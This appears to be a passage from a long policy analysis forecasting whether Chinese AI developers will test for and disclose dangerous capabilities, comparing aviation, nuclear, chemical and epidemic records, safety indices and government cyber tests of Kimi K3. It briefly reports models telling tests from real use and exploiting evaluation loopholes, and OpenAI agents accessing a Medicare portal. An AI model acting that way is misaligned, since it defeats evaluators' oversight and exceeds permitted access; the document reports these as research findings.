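Drexel and Kelley's argument that China will be careless with AI assumes that Chinese AI companies will behave as Chinese officials and industries did in earlier disasters. They are using those disasters as a *reference class*, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as comparable when estimating how likely something is. But a Chinese AI developer belongs to many reference classes. It is a Chinese organisation that handles a hazard, a company with foreign rivals, and a firm under a powerful regulator. An analyst will find delay and concealment in Chinese epidemics but few crashes among Chinese airlines since the late 1990s, so the choice of class can determine the forecast before anyone has looked at an AI company.

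A country's safety record can change greatly even within one industry. In the early 2000s, according to the Macau Daily Times, as many as 6,000 to 7,000 Chinese miners died in a year because owners skimped on safety to raise profits. The government then cracked down on small and often illegal mines and jailed operators whose gross negligence had killed people. Officially reported deaths later fell below 1,000 a year. An analyst who treated the early 2000s as typical would not have predicted most of that decline.

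No rule determines which industries to compare with AI. An analyst can make the choice less arbitrary by selecting cases for features that could plausibly cause the outcome, such as who learns of a danger first, what that person would lose by reporting it, and whether anyone else could detect it. The analyst should list these features before checking how each case ended. If another group of industries fits equally well but reverses the forecast, the dispute is about which group AI resembles more, which evidence can help settle.

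### Ding and Li's puzzle

The most direct challenge to the pessimistic predictions comes from a study by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and his co-author Li, which a journal accepted in January 2026. China has built a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model when it was helping India improve its airlines' safety. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funded his work, Ding said people usually associate good control of dangerous technology with strong democratic institutions, a free press, and a civil society that can expose companies when they hide violations. China, by contrast, has an authoritarian government and is a developing country where technology may outpace regulation, so the obvious precedents are Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and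 the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India.

Ding and Li use interviews and safety data to study three industries: nuclear power from 1987 to 2016, civil aviation from 1990 to 2008, and chemicals from 2002 to 2021. Their nuclear data include performance indicators from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which can be used to compare Chinese plants with an advanced international standard. Such indicators cover things like unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. They are good evidence of how well a plant runs from day to day, but weaker evidence of how it would cope with a rare disaster.

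Chinese aviation shows how large the change was. Crashes near Guilin in 1992 and Xi'an in 1994 killed 141 and 160 people. In November 2009, the independent Flight Safety Foundation gave China's aviation regulator an award for an "excellent safety record", achieved while the country's air traffic grew at twice the world average rate.

### Why competitors help the weakest firm

Ding and Li's explanation starts with a reputation that firms share. It runs in these steps:

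1. The public finds it hard to tell a safe operator from an unsafe one, so an accident at one firm harms them all.
2. Strong firms therefore have a stake in how the weakest firm performs, even if it is foreign.
3. Their industry association admits weak firms, because a firm outside it can still cause the accident that hurts everyone.
4. Members share incidents and performance data in confidence, and the association compares them.
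5. A firm that ranks badly faces pressure from its peers and gets technical help from them.
6. Its safety improves, although the public may never see the ranking.

An association that works like this is a *reputation collective*. Operators founded WANO in 1989, in response to Chernobyl. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 also harmed operators abroad, including Chinese operators, who had no part in it. Some countries afterward shut reactors or dropped plans for new ones, and China stopped building new nuclear facilities for fifteen months, as Dialogue Earth's *Public fears check Chinese nuclear* recounts.

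The fourth step depends on confidentiality. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that a poorly performing nuclear plant might refuse to submit its data if the public could see them, but would be more willing if only its peers could. He thinks private naming and shaming has worked better than public naming and shaming in some of these industries.

Unlike a reputation collective, a *certification club* admits only firms that already meet a standard, and gives them a badge to show customers. It keeps weaker firms out because they would make the badge less credible. If Chinese firms start below the standard, a certification club would exclude them and leave their practices unchanged, while a reputation collective has a reason to admit them. An association's membership rules are therefore the first thing to check when predicting whether it will raise Chinese standards.

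The chemical industry is the hardest test of the theory. American producers adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme, in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. A shared reputation evidently isn't enough to make firms improve, and a firm can benefit from the association's good name while leaving the costly work to others.

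Chemistry World's *Government policy drive continues, as self-regulation also grows* reports that Chinese companies began joining the same programme in larger numbers after 2014, with multinational firms leading. Progress was slow because Chinese companies did not follow the international association's procedures for reporting their performance. Without comparable figures, peers can't rank a firm or press it to improve. Two of China's worst industrial accidents also fall within Ding and Li's chemical period: the explosions at a Tianjin chemical warehouse in 2015, which killed 173 people, and at a plant in Xiangshui in 2019, which killed 78.

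### Other explanations for the Chinese record

Industry associations changed, and so did companies and regulators. The economists Brandt and Rawski (2019) credit the growth of China's nuclear industry to domestic upgrading and international cooperation. They were surprised by how much initiative companies took and how strong safety oversight was. In aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation gave its award to a regulator, praising it for moving from checking compliance with rules towards judging airlines by their results.

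Technology also mattered. *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) describes how China imported an established French reactor design for its plant at Daya Bay, then added better earthquake resistance, a longer-lasting reactor vessel and digital controls. A country that builds most of its reactors late can start with designs that include lessons from other countries' accidents.

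These causes are hard to separate because foreign designs, foreign advice and membership of foreign associations tended to arrive together. Coal mining helps a little to separate them, because the newspaper attributes the fall in deaths to the state closing mines and sending people to prison, not to mine owners comparing their records in private. The Chinese state can therefore improve safety by coercion when it wants to, at least where deaths are easy to count.

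Airlines, coal mines and chemical plants operated in the same country, under the same party, in overlapping years, yet their records diverged. A shared national culture might have affected all of them, but it can't by itself explain the divergence. Neither can regime type, so a forecaster has to combine either one with something specific to the industry.

### Punishing silence

An industry can't learn from near misses if its staff hide them. In the United States, rules protect pilots and technicians who report them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

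Ding found that Chinese aviation staff feared they would suffer for reporting their own or a colleague's mistakes. According to his early interviews, China increased the punishment for failing to report. He told Schmidt Sciences that the two countries reached equally rigorous reporting by different means. An analyst who treated the staff's fear as a fixed cultural trait could have predicted that reporting would stay poor.

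The logic can be put in one inequality. Suppose a pilot expects a penalty *r* for an incident that he reports and a penalty *c* for one that he conceals, and puts the chance of discovery at *q*. If he cares only about penalties, he will report when

*r* < *q* × *c*

American practice lowers *r*, the penalty for reporting, and the Chinese reform raised *c*, the penalty for concealment that is discovered. If *r* is 10 and *c* is 100, a person reports only when the chance of discovery exceeds 10 per cent. Heavy punishment therefore works only if there is a good chance of detection. An airliner carries flight recorders, and air traffic controllers and passengers may notice that something went wrong. The only record of a dangerous result in an AI company's internal test may be a log on the company's own servers. A Chinese rule that punished silence about such results might achieve little unless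 inspectors could read the logs. An American rule that protected employees who reported them would depend less on inspection, though the employees would still have to trust it.

### Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19

The pessimistic cases differ in who withheld the information. At Chernobyl, Soviet designers had known since tests in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it, but the operators on shift did not know how dangerous this could be. The reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Leaders in Moscow heard within hours, and the authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat on the afternoon of the 27th, but they told neither the wider public nor foreign governments. On the morning of the 28th, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. Soviet television broadcast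 a short statement that evening. Mikhail Gorbachev did not address the country until 14 May. In August, Soviet scientists gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a long, detailed account in which they put most of the blame on the operators.

The SARS outbreak began in Guangdong province in November 2002. In late January 2003 a team of experts described the disease to the province's health officials in a top-secret report, so few people could read it. The province publicly acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February. In early April the health minister was still telling the public that the disease was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that Beijing hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted, and *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing,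 and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339.

China then built an online system through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to the national authorities, but it did not prevent a delay with COVID-19. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission alerted the city's hospitals to an unexplained pneumonia, and the doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates about it. The next day, the city announced 27 cases and said it had found no clear sign of spread between people. Police reprimanded Li on 3 January. The Associated Press later reported from internal documents that on 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. China did not publicly admit that people could infect one another until 20 January.

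During SARS, information was slow to leave the province and the military hospitals. In those six days of January 2020, by contrast, the national leadership already had the warning and had told the provinces but not the public. A forecast that officials will "hide bad news" fits both cases, but an AI regulator would receive the news only in the second.

All three cases support the claim that authoritarian governments often delay telling the public about an emergency. They give weaker support to a claim about Chinese culture, since one of them isn't Chinese. The officials involved feared blame for an emergency in their own territory, whereas a company whose model fails a test has commercial reasons to keep quiet, whether or not it operates in a democracy.

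### Boeing's missing alert

Boeing began delivering its 737 MAX in May 2017. Within months its engineers discovered that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the aircraft. The alert was meant to warn pilots when two sensors gave different readings of the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing decided that the fault did not endanger the aircraft and put off the repair to a later software update. It told neither the airlines nor the American regulator. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after one of those sensors had sent false readings to an automatic system that pushed the nose down. Boeing informed the regulator about the alert only after this crash. Indonesian investigators later listed the missing alert among the contributing factors. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. In May 2019, Boeing published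 its account of when it had discovered the fault.

The delay lasted over a year, even though the United States has the best-known protections for people who report aviation hazards. Those protections cover pilots and technicians, and do little to change what a manufacturer loses by admitting a defect in its best-selling product. A free press and Congress later uncovered a great deal, which is a real advantage over the Chinese cases, but this came after 346 deaths. One American example can't establish that democracies are as secretive as China, but it does make a company's concealment of a known fault weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese habit.

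The Boeing case may be the closer analogy for AI, because the fault was in a product's software and a private company found it first. Outsiders eventually notice nuclear fallout because it crosses borders, and epidemics because they fill hospitals. But nobody outside Boeing was likely to notice the missing alert while the sensors worked, and a dangerous capability that a developer finds in an unreleased model is even harder for outsiders to detect.

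### Safe plants and closed files

An industry can become safer while disclosing little to the public. Lam and colleagues found strengths in the design and operation of Chinese reactors, but also inadequate transparency, fragmented regulation, too few safety professionals and a weak safety culture. (Safety culture here means an organisation's habits in handling hazards, not a nation's beliefs about force.) They also analysed 1,082 articles on nuclear energy published in three state-run English-language newspapers between March 2008 and March 2013, and found that words related to safety became much more prominent after Fukushima. They took the articles as a sign of the government's concern, but the plants' operating record is better evidence of what the government did.

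China disclosed some safety information after Fukushima. Inspectors spent nine months examining its civilian nuclear facilities, and in June 2012 the nuclear safety regulator published a report. It concluded that the risks were under control but listed improvements to flood protection, emergency water supplies and backup power, with deadlines up to 2015. The government approved three nuclear plans that October but did not publish the full texts of two of them. A columnist in Nuclear Engineering International was alarmed by a study, which drew on 500 interviews, of how industry and government had communicated with rural residents near the Zhangzhou plant. He feared that these public-relations methods would cause trouble later for the whole building programme.

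China's aviation authorities were also more open about one crash than another. In August 2010 a Henan Airlines jet crashed at Yichun and killed 44 people, and in 2012 the government published a full investigation report. In March 2022 a China Eastern jet crashed in Guangxi and killed all 132 people on board. Two years later the regulator had issued only short progress statements, which reported no fault in the aircraft before take-off and gave no cause for the crash. Neither crash made flying in China unusually dangerous by world standards.

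An analyst forecasting testing should look at safety performance and at reporting inside the industry. One forecasting public disclosure should look at what the authorities published after accidents, where the Chinese record is much patchier. Ding and Li's argument implies that public disclosure discourages reporting inside the industry, since firms share more with their peers when they expect the public not to see it.

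### Whether the comparison carries over to AI

Ding and Li's three cases are a sensible place to look for a mechanism that makes Chinese industries safer, but they can't show how often it operates. Ding told Schmidt Sciences that the project began with the surprising success of nuclear power and aviation, so at least those two were chosen because they had already improved. The chemicals case is less favorable, which makes the selection less one-sided. The choice of dates also matters, because the aviation period ends in 2008 and so leaves out the 2010 Yichun crash.

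The mechanism requires an accident to hurt competitors as well as the firm responsible, which is only partly true of AI. An airline passenger who becomes afraid of flying avoids every airline, whereas a business that distrusts one AI model can switch to another within days. A Chinese developer might even win customers after an American accident like the Hugging Face attack. Developers in the same country probably have a stronger shared interest in preventing accidents, because a regulator that reacts to one company's failure is likely to impose new rules on all of them. If so, Chinese developers have more reason to watch over one another than American developers do to help them.

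AI also has no equivalent of WANO. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, comes closest on the American side, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But its members have been American companies, and, like a certification club, it was set up to admit developers that had already shown a strong commitment to safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China abroad, but that role does not give it a confidential ranking of Chinese and foreign developers' test failures.

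The third difficulty is measurement. Airlines can count crashes per million flights and nuclear operators can count unplanned shutdowns, but AI developers have not agreed on what counts as a near miss. Ding said in the interview that people lacked a concrete picture of an AI accident and that, fortunately, none had caused severe loss of life, which has usually prompted new safety bodies in other industries. The Hugging Face attack has since given people a concrete example, but it did not cause deaths, as the accident that preceded WANO did.

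The aviation and nuclear records show that Chinese institutions can run a dangerous technology safely, but they don't yet justify forecasting that AI companies will match them. That forecast would be much stronger if Chinese and American developers joined a body that collected test failures confidentially and helped weaker members fix them. Foreign analysts would probably learn that the body existed long before they learned about any of the failures reported to it.

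## Checking the prediction against what developers test and disclose

AI companies register models, sign pledges, publish documents about their tests, and answer or ignore questionnaires. Outsiders also test the models they release. AI companies don't have decades of accident statistics, as airlines do, but a forecaster can use these records instead of assumptions about a country, as long as testing and disclosure are kept separate. For testing, the useful facts are which danger someone looked for, in which model, and whether they looked before or after release. For disclosure, the useful facts are what the developer revealed, to whom, and how long it had known.

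### What Chinese rules require

The 2023 rules require developers to register their models and pass a security assessment, but only for public-facing services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). On that wording, a company does not have to register a model it uses only internally or have it assessed, although its engineers may first discover a dangerous capability during internal use.

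The national standard with the 2,000 test questions sets out the assessment in detail. Its 31 risks fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service. None of these headings covers whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, break into a network or escape its operators' control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly target harmful content and security failures. They recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that regulators do not already require them.

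Official guidance does mention such dangers. TC260, a national standards committee, and China's computer emergency response team published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, revised it in September 2025, and issued another version in September 2026. The 2025 revision lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among its risks, but it is not binding.

The Chinese standard on AI incidents has a similar emphasis. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, it covers harmful content, data leaks and tampering, and attacks on AI systems, with four levels of severity. A model that shares hacking techniques counts as a content problem. The standard doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, but Concordia AI thinks the standard's reporting channels could later be used for more catastrophic incidents.

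Political content may be taking up more of the compulsory testing. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study by two other groups that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI. But outside the compulsory system, state-backed institutions have also begun to test for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. According to Zhang and colleagues, CAICT rated two of them high risk and was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model.

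Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has since invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. Registration is voluntary, so the companies that register may be those that expect to do well.

TC260 now also has a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting on 31 March 2026, according to Concordia AI. If the group issued a binding test for dangerous capabilities, that would count against the political-control argument, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such test. There is also reason to doubt that one will come soon, because Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated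 think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Someone who simply predicted Chinese secrecy would not have expected state-affiliated researchers to publish such unflattering findings, though the companies themselves may still disclose little.

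### What Chinese developers do beyond the rules

In December 2024, seventeen companies pledged to assess safety before release and to continue testing afterwards, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In July 2025 the pledge gained a clause on assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Completed tests are better evidence of developers' practices than these declarations.

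Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, has published some. In July 2025, together with Concordia AI, it released a framework that sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and closer oversight. If it crosses the "red line", the developer may have to suspend its development or release. The laboratory also tested 18 models that month in seven areas:

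- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion

Some models reached the yellow zone, but none crossed a red line.

This evaluation refutes the claim that Chinese researchers don't test for the dangers that worry their Western colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about commercial developers, because a research institute that tests finished models has no launch date to meet. Alibaba or Moonshot could act quite differently in the last weeks before a release.

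DeepSeek's record shows the difference between testing and disclosure unusually clearly. Zhang and colleagues note that the company has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but did not publish the evaluations. It has been more open about how capable its models are. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company's admission, in the technical paper for its 2026 model V4, that the model trails the best systems by about three to six months. DeepSeek therefore isn't hiding everything, but it may be more open about capability because customers comparing prices want to know about it and may never ask about self-replication.

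Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has gone further. It delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Delaying the release for that reason implies that somebody had assessed the model's hacking ability before the weights came out.

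In August 2026 Z.ai also opened a public site for security flaws that its models had found. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's claim that there were more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were critical or high in severity. This disclosure is useful, but it covers flaws in other people's software. The site advertises GLM's abilities and doesn't record its failures, so it doesn't test the prediction that Chinese companies will hide such failures.

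### Counting published frameworks

The difference between the two countries looks large when researchers count published documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It draws on information that was public by the end of 2025 and on correspondence with the developers. One of the five agents whose developers are incorporated in China had a published safety framework, compared with 15 of all 30 agents.

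Five is a small group. Suppose the 15 frameworks had fallen at random among the 30 agents. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the chance that five particular agents would get one framework or none is

[C(15, 0) × C(15, 5) + C(15, 1) × C(15, 4)] / C(30, 5) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. The count is what one would expect if Chinese companies published less, but it would not be a great surprise if they didn't.

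Staufer and colleagues also warn that the Chinese companies may comply in ways that are not publicly documented. Two native Chinese speakers checked the coverage of frameworks, including those available only in Mandarin, so language is probably not the main problem. But a company that wrote an internal policy and showed it only to its regulator would still have counted as having none.

The count also depends on how a framework is defined. Staufer and colleagues' index credits only one Chinese company, Z.ai, with a framework. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stated that Z.ai had no published framework. Both may be right, since Staufer and colleagues counted "safety or trust frameworks" in general, while the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, looked for a full plan for managing the risks of frontier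 models. An analyst who cites either figure needs to say which kind of document it counts.

The same index shows how little American companies publish about the agents they sell. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. American companies made 21 of the 30, so at least 16 of those 25 are American. Public information ranged from all eight safety categories for Anthropic's Claude Code to one for the Chinese developer Moonshot's agent.

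### Grading companies across the two countries

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table gives overall scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and grades in three of the areas.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
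|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

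The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01 points, almost twice as large. Country accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation among these eight companies, and differences between companies in the same country account for the other 57 per cent. Most of the variation within countries is among the American companies, since the Chinese scores are close together.

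Nationality still has some use for forecasting. In 13 of the 15 possible American–Chinese pairs, the American company scores higher. In the other two, xAI scores lower than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But this pattern is specific to the index and doesn't justify the same confidence about a particular company's tests, because knowing that the company is xAI is more informative than knowing that it is American.

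An explanation based on competitive position fits the bottom half of the table at least as well as one based on national culture. Mistral comes last although it operates in a democracy, under the European Union's AI law. It has fewer resources than Google and is trying to catch up with the leading developers, as are the Chinese companies and arguably xAI.

All three Chinese companies fail in risk assessment, where the evidence is mostly what companies have published about their own tests. In the "current harms" area, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score above Meta and xAI and just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That area relies more on outsiders' measurements of the models, though it also covers matters such as watermarking, privacy and military use. A company can evidently have a fairly well-behaved model while publishing almost no evidence of how it made the model behave that way.

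This pattern could mean that the index rewards publication in English. The institute tried to prevent that: it gave graders a description of China's regulatory system, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. But five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation: the G7's reporting scheme, the EU's code of practice, the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, the institute's own survey and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. None of them covers the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024. A company that deals with its own regulator but ignores foreign schemes will therefore score badly on information sharing, regardless of what it shares at home.

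Chinese companies may soon have a commercial reason to follow these foreign rules. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that a growing share of their revenue comes from outside China. If their English-language safety documents improve as foreign sales grow, a fixed cultural preference for secrecy would poorly explain why they published so little before.

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful.

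Concordia AI avoids part of this problem by measuring models directly, so a company can't improve its results by publishing a good policy in English. Concordia's monitoring platform tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, and *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* lists the platform's four subjects as cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends cover frontier models worldwide, so they don't support a claim about one country, and they describe finished models rather than the tests developers ran before release.

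### What government tests of Chinese models reveal

The seven Chinese developers that Remler identifies release capable models with open weights, which a foreign government can test without asking the developer. Outsiders may therefore be able to find a dangerous capability even if the company publishes nothing about it. The leading American models are mostly closed, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation to examine them as thoroughly.

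The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has run several such tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months. The two figures come from different methods, so the difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek exaggerated, and both put the company behind. DeepSeek's public account of its capability was therefore roughly right, but the comparison can't show whether the company looked for dangers.

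CAISI's test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how outsiders can see the effects of compulsory political testing. CAISI asked models politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and scored how closely the answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. In one comparison, it reported about 26 per cent agreement for Kimi K2 Thinking and judged the model as censored as one of DeepSeek's. If political tests visibly affect a model's behaviour, an analyst can look for similar effects from tests for dangerous capabilities.

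The best opportunity so far to check the prediction is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a two-part joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first test used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model starts from a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3's overall score was 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

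In the second part, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no active defenders, so success shows only that a model can attack small, weakly protected systems when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

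The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. It is tempting to conclude that Moonshot never tested for cyber misuse, but the finding fits at least three histories:

- Moonshot did not test whether the model would help with attacks.
- It tested, found that the model would help, and released it anyway, perhaps because defenders need the same skills or because rivals' models were stronger.
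- It tested an earlier version or a milder kind of request, and its safeguards failed on the harder one.

The first is a failure to test and the second is a decision about acceptable risk, but an outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell them apart. A refusal would be ambiguous too, since a fast follower's model might have learned to refuse by training on another company's outputs, without the follower testing anything itself.

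The result also doesn't show that American safeguards are better. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The capability scores are therefore comparable, but the test did not compare the companies' safeguards.

Concordia AI has since reported that Moonshot's Kimi now has curbs on cyber offence. This is more informative than the outside test alone because it suggests that Moonshot responds to evidence of danger, although the sequence doesn't prove that the test was the reason for the curbs.

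### The same measures applied to American developers

American developers publish far more about their tests, some of it in detail. They usually publish a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, limits and test results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies worldwide that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow one since 1 January 2026. Many of them did so before the law took effect, so the law can't be the only reason.

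*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" let most companies put off deciding whether to take serious steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. American developers clearly lead in having frameworks, but frameworks of this quality give a forecaster only limited help in predicting what those developers will decide.

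Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. In either country, a clean result in a system card is therefore stronger evidence that the developer tested the model than that the model is safe.

OpenAI's Medicare case is one of the few American disclosures with a known timeline. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. The time it took to discover the access reflects on its monitoring. The delay in disclosure after that was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI made the discovery.

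Under the EU's code of practice, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California's law allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. It isn't clear that any of these rules would have covered the Medicare access, but even the shortest possible delay in that case was twice the EU limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

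As with Boeing's missing alert, the likely reasons for waiting (an investigation takes time, and an admission is costly) apply in both countries.

The case also shows that the evidence is biased toward public disclosures. Outsiders can measure OpenAI's delay because the dates became public. If a Chinese developer had discovered a similar intrusion, told its regulator the next day, and published nothing, it would have disclosed faster than OpenAI but would look to observers in Washington as if it had told nobody.

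### How to read silence

A developer that has published nothing about a particular test may not have run it, may have run it and kept the result to itself (as DeepSeek reportedly did with self-replication), or may have given the result only to the state. Which explanation is most likely depends on how often companies that run such tests publish the results.

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks for a publication, that the developer ran the test, and let *d* be the chance that a developer that ran it would publish the result. If a thorough search finds nothing, the probability that it ran the test falls to

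*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

A forecaster might start with a 50 per cent probability that a company tests its models, then search for published results and find none. If companies that test publish nine times out of ten, the probability falls to 9 per cent. If they publish one time in ten, it falls only to 47 per cent.

The more secretive Chinese companies are, the weaker their silence about testing is as evidence that they are careless. An analyst who is confident that they are secretive and argues that they are also careless therefore needs other evidence that they don't test, such as a dangerous behaviour that even a basic test would have caught.

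When a leading American developer doesn't report a test, the omission is usually stronger evidence that it didn't run one, because its closest rivals publish system cards and California requires a framework. The Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on whether its models could automate AI research, and for the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the institute's survey. Neither fact proves that xAI didn't run the test, but they should lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that it did more than the same gap at DeepSeek would.

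The third possibility, that a company reports only to the state, needs particular care because it could be used to explain away any gap in the Chinese record. It is plausible for political content, which companies must test for before releasing a product. It is less plausible for biological weapons or self-replication, since no Chinese rule yet requires companies to test for them and there may be no results to report. A company might still volunteer such results or take part in one of CAICT's assessments. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned according to the Asia Society, may also have channels to officials that no registry records.

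Later events can help decide between these possibilities. If a company delays a release over a specific risk, that suggests it had tested for that risk. If a state-backed tester publishes results for each company, private reports become easier to check. And if an outside test finds a serious danger and the developer has a targeted fix ready within days, the developer had probably already found the problem. Without such evidence, a forecaster should record "no public evidence" instead of "no test" and estimate the probability that the developer ran the test.

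## Predicting safety practice in military AI programmes

A foreign government can download a Chinese company's open-weight model and test it by attacking it, but it can't do that with the software that guides a Chinese missile. Armed forces also have a stronger reason than companies to keep test results secret, because results that show when a weapon fails would help an enemy. When Elsa Kania reviewed the public evidence in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had not even released a policy describing how it tests.

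Analysts of military AI programmes work from doctrine, officers' articles, procurement notices and exercises, which rarely reveal test results. They tend to infer the missing information from national strategic culture. Because few outcomes become public, a mistaken forecast can go uncorrected for years.

### What the public sources can show

| Source | Testing | Human control | Disclosure | How it misleads |
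|---|---|---|---|---|
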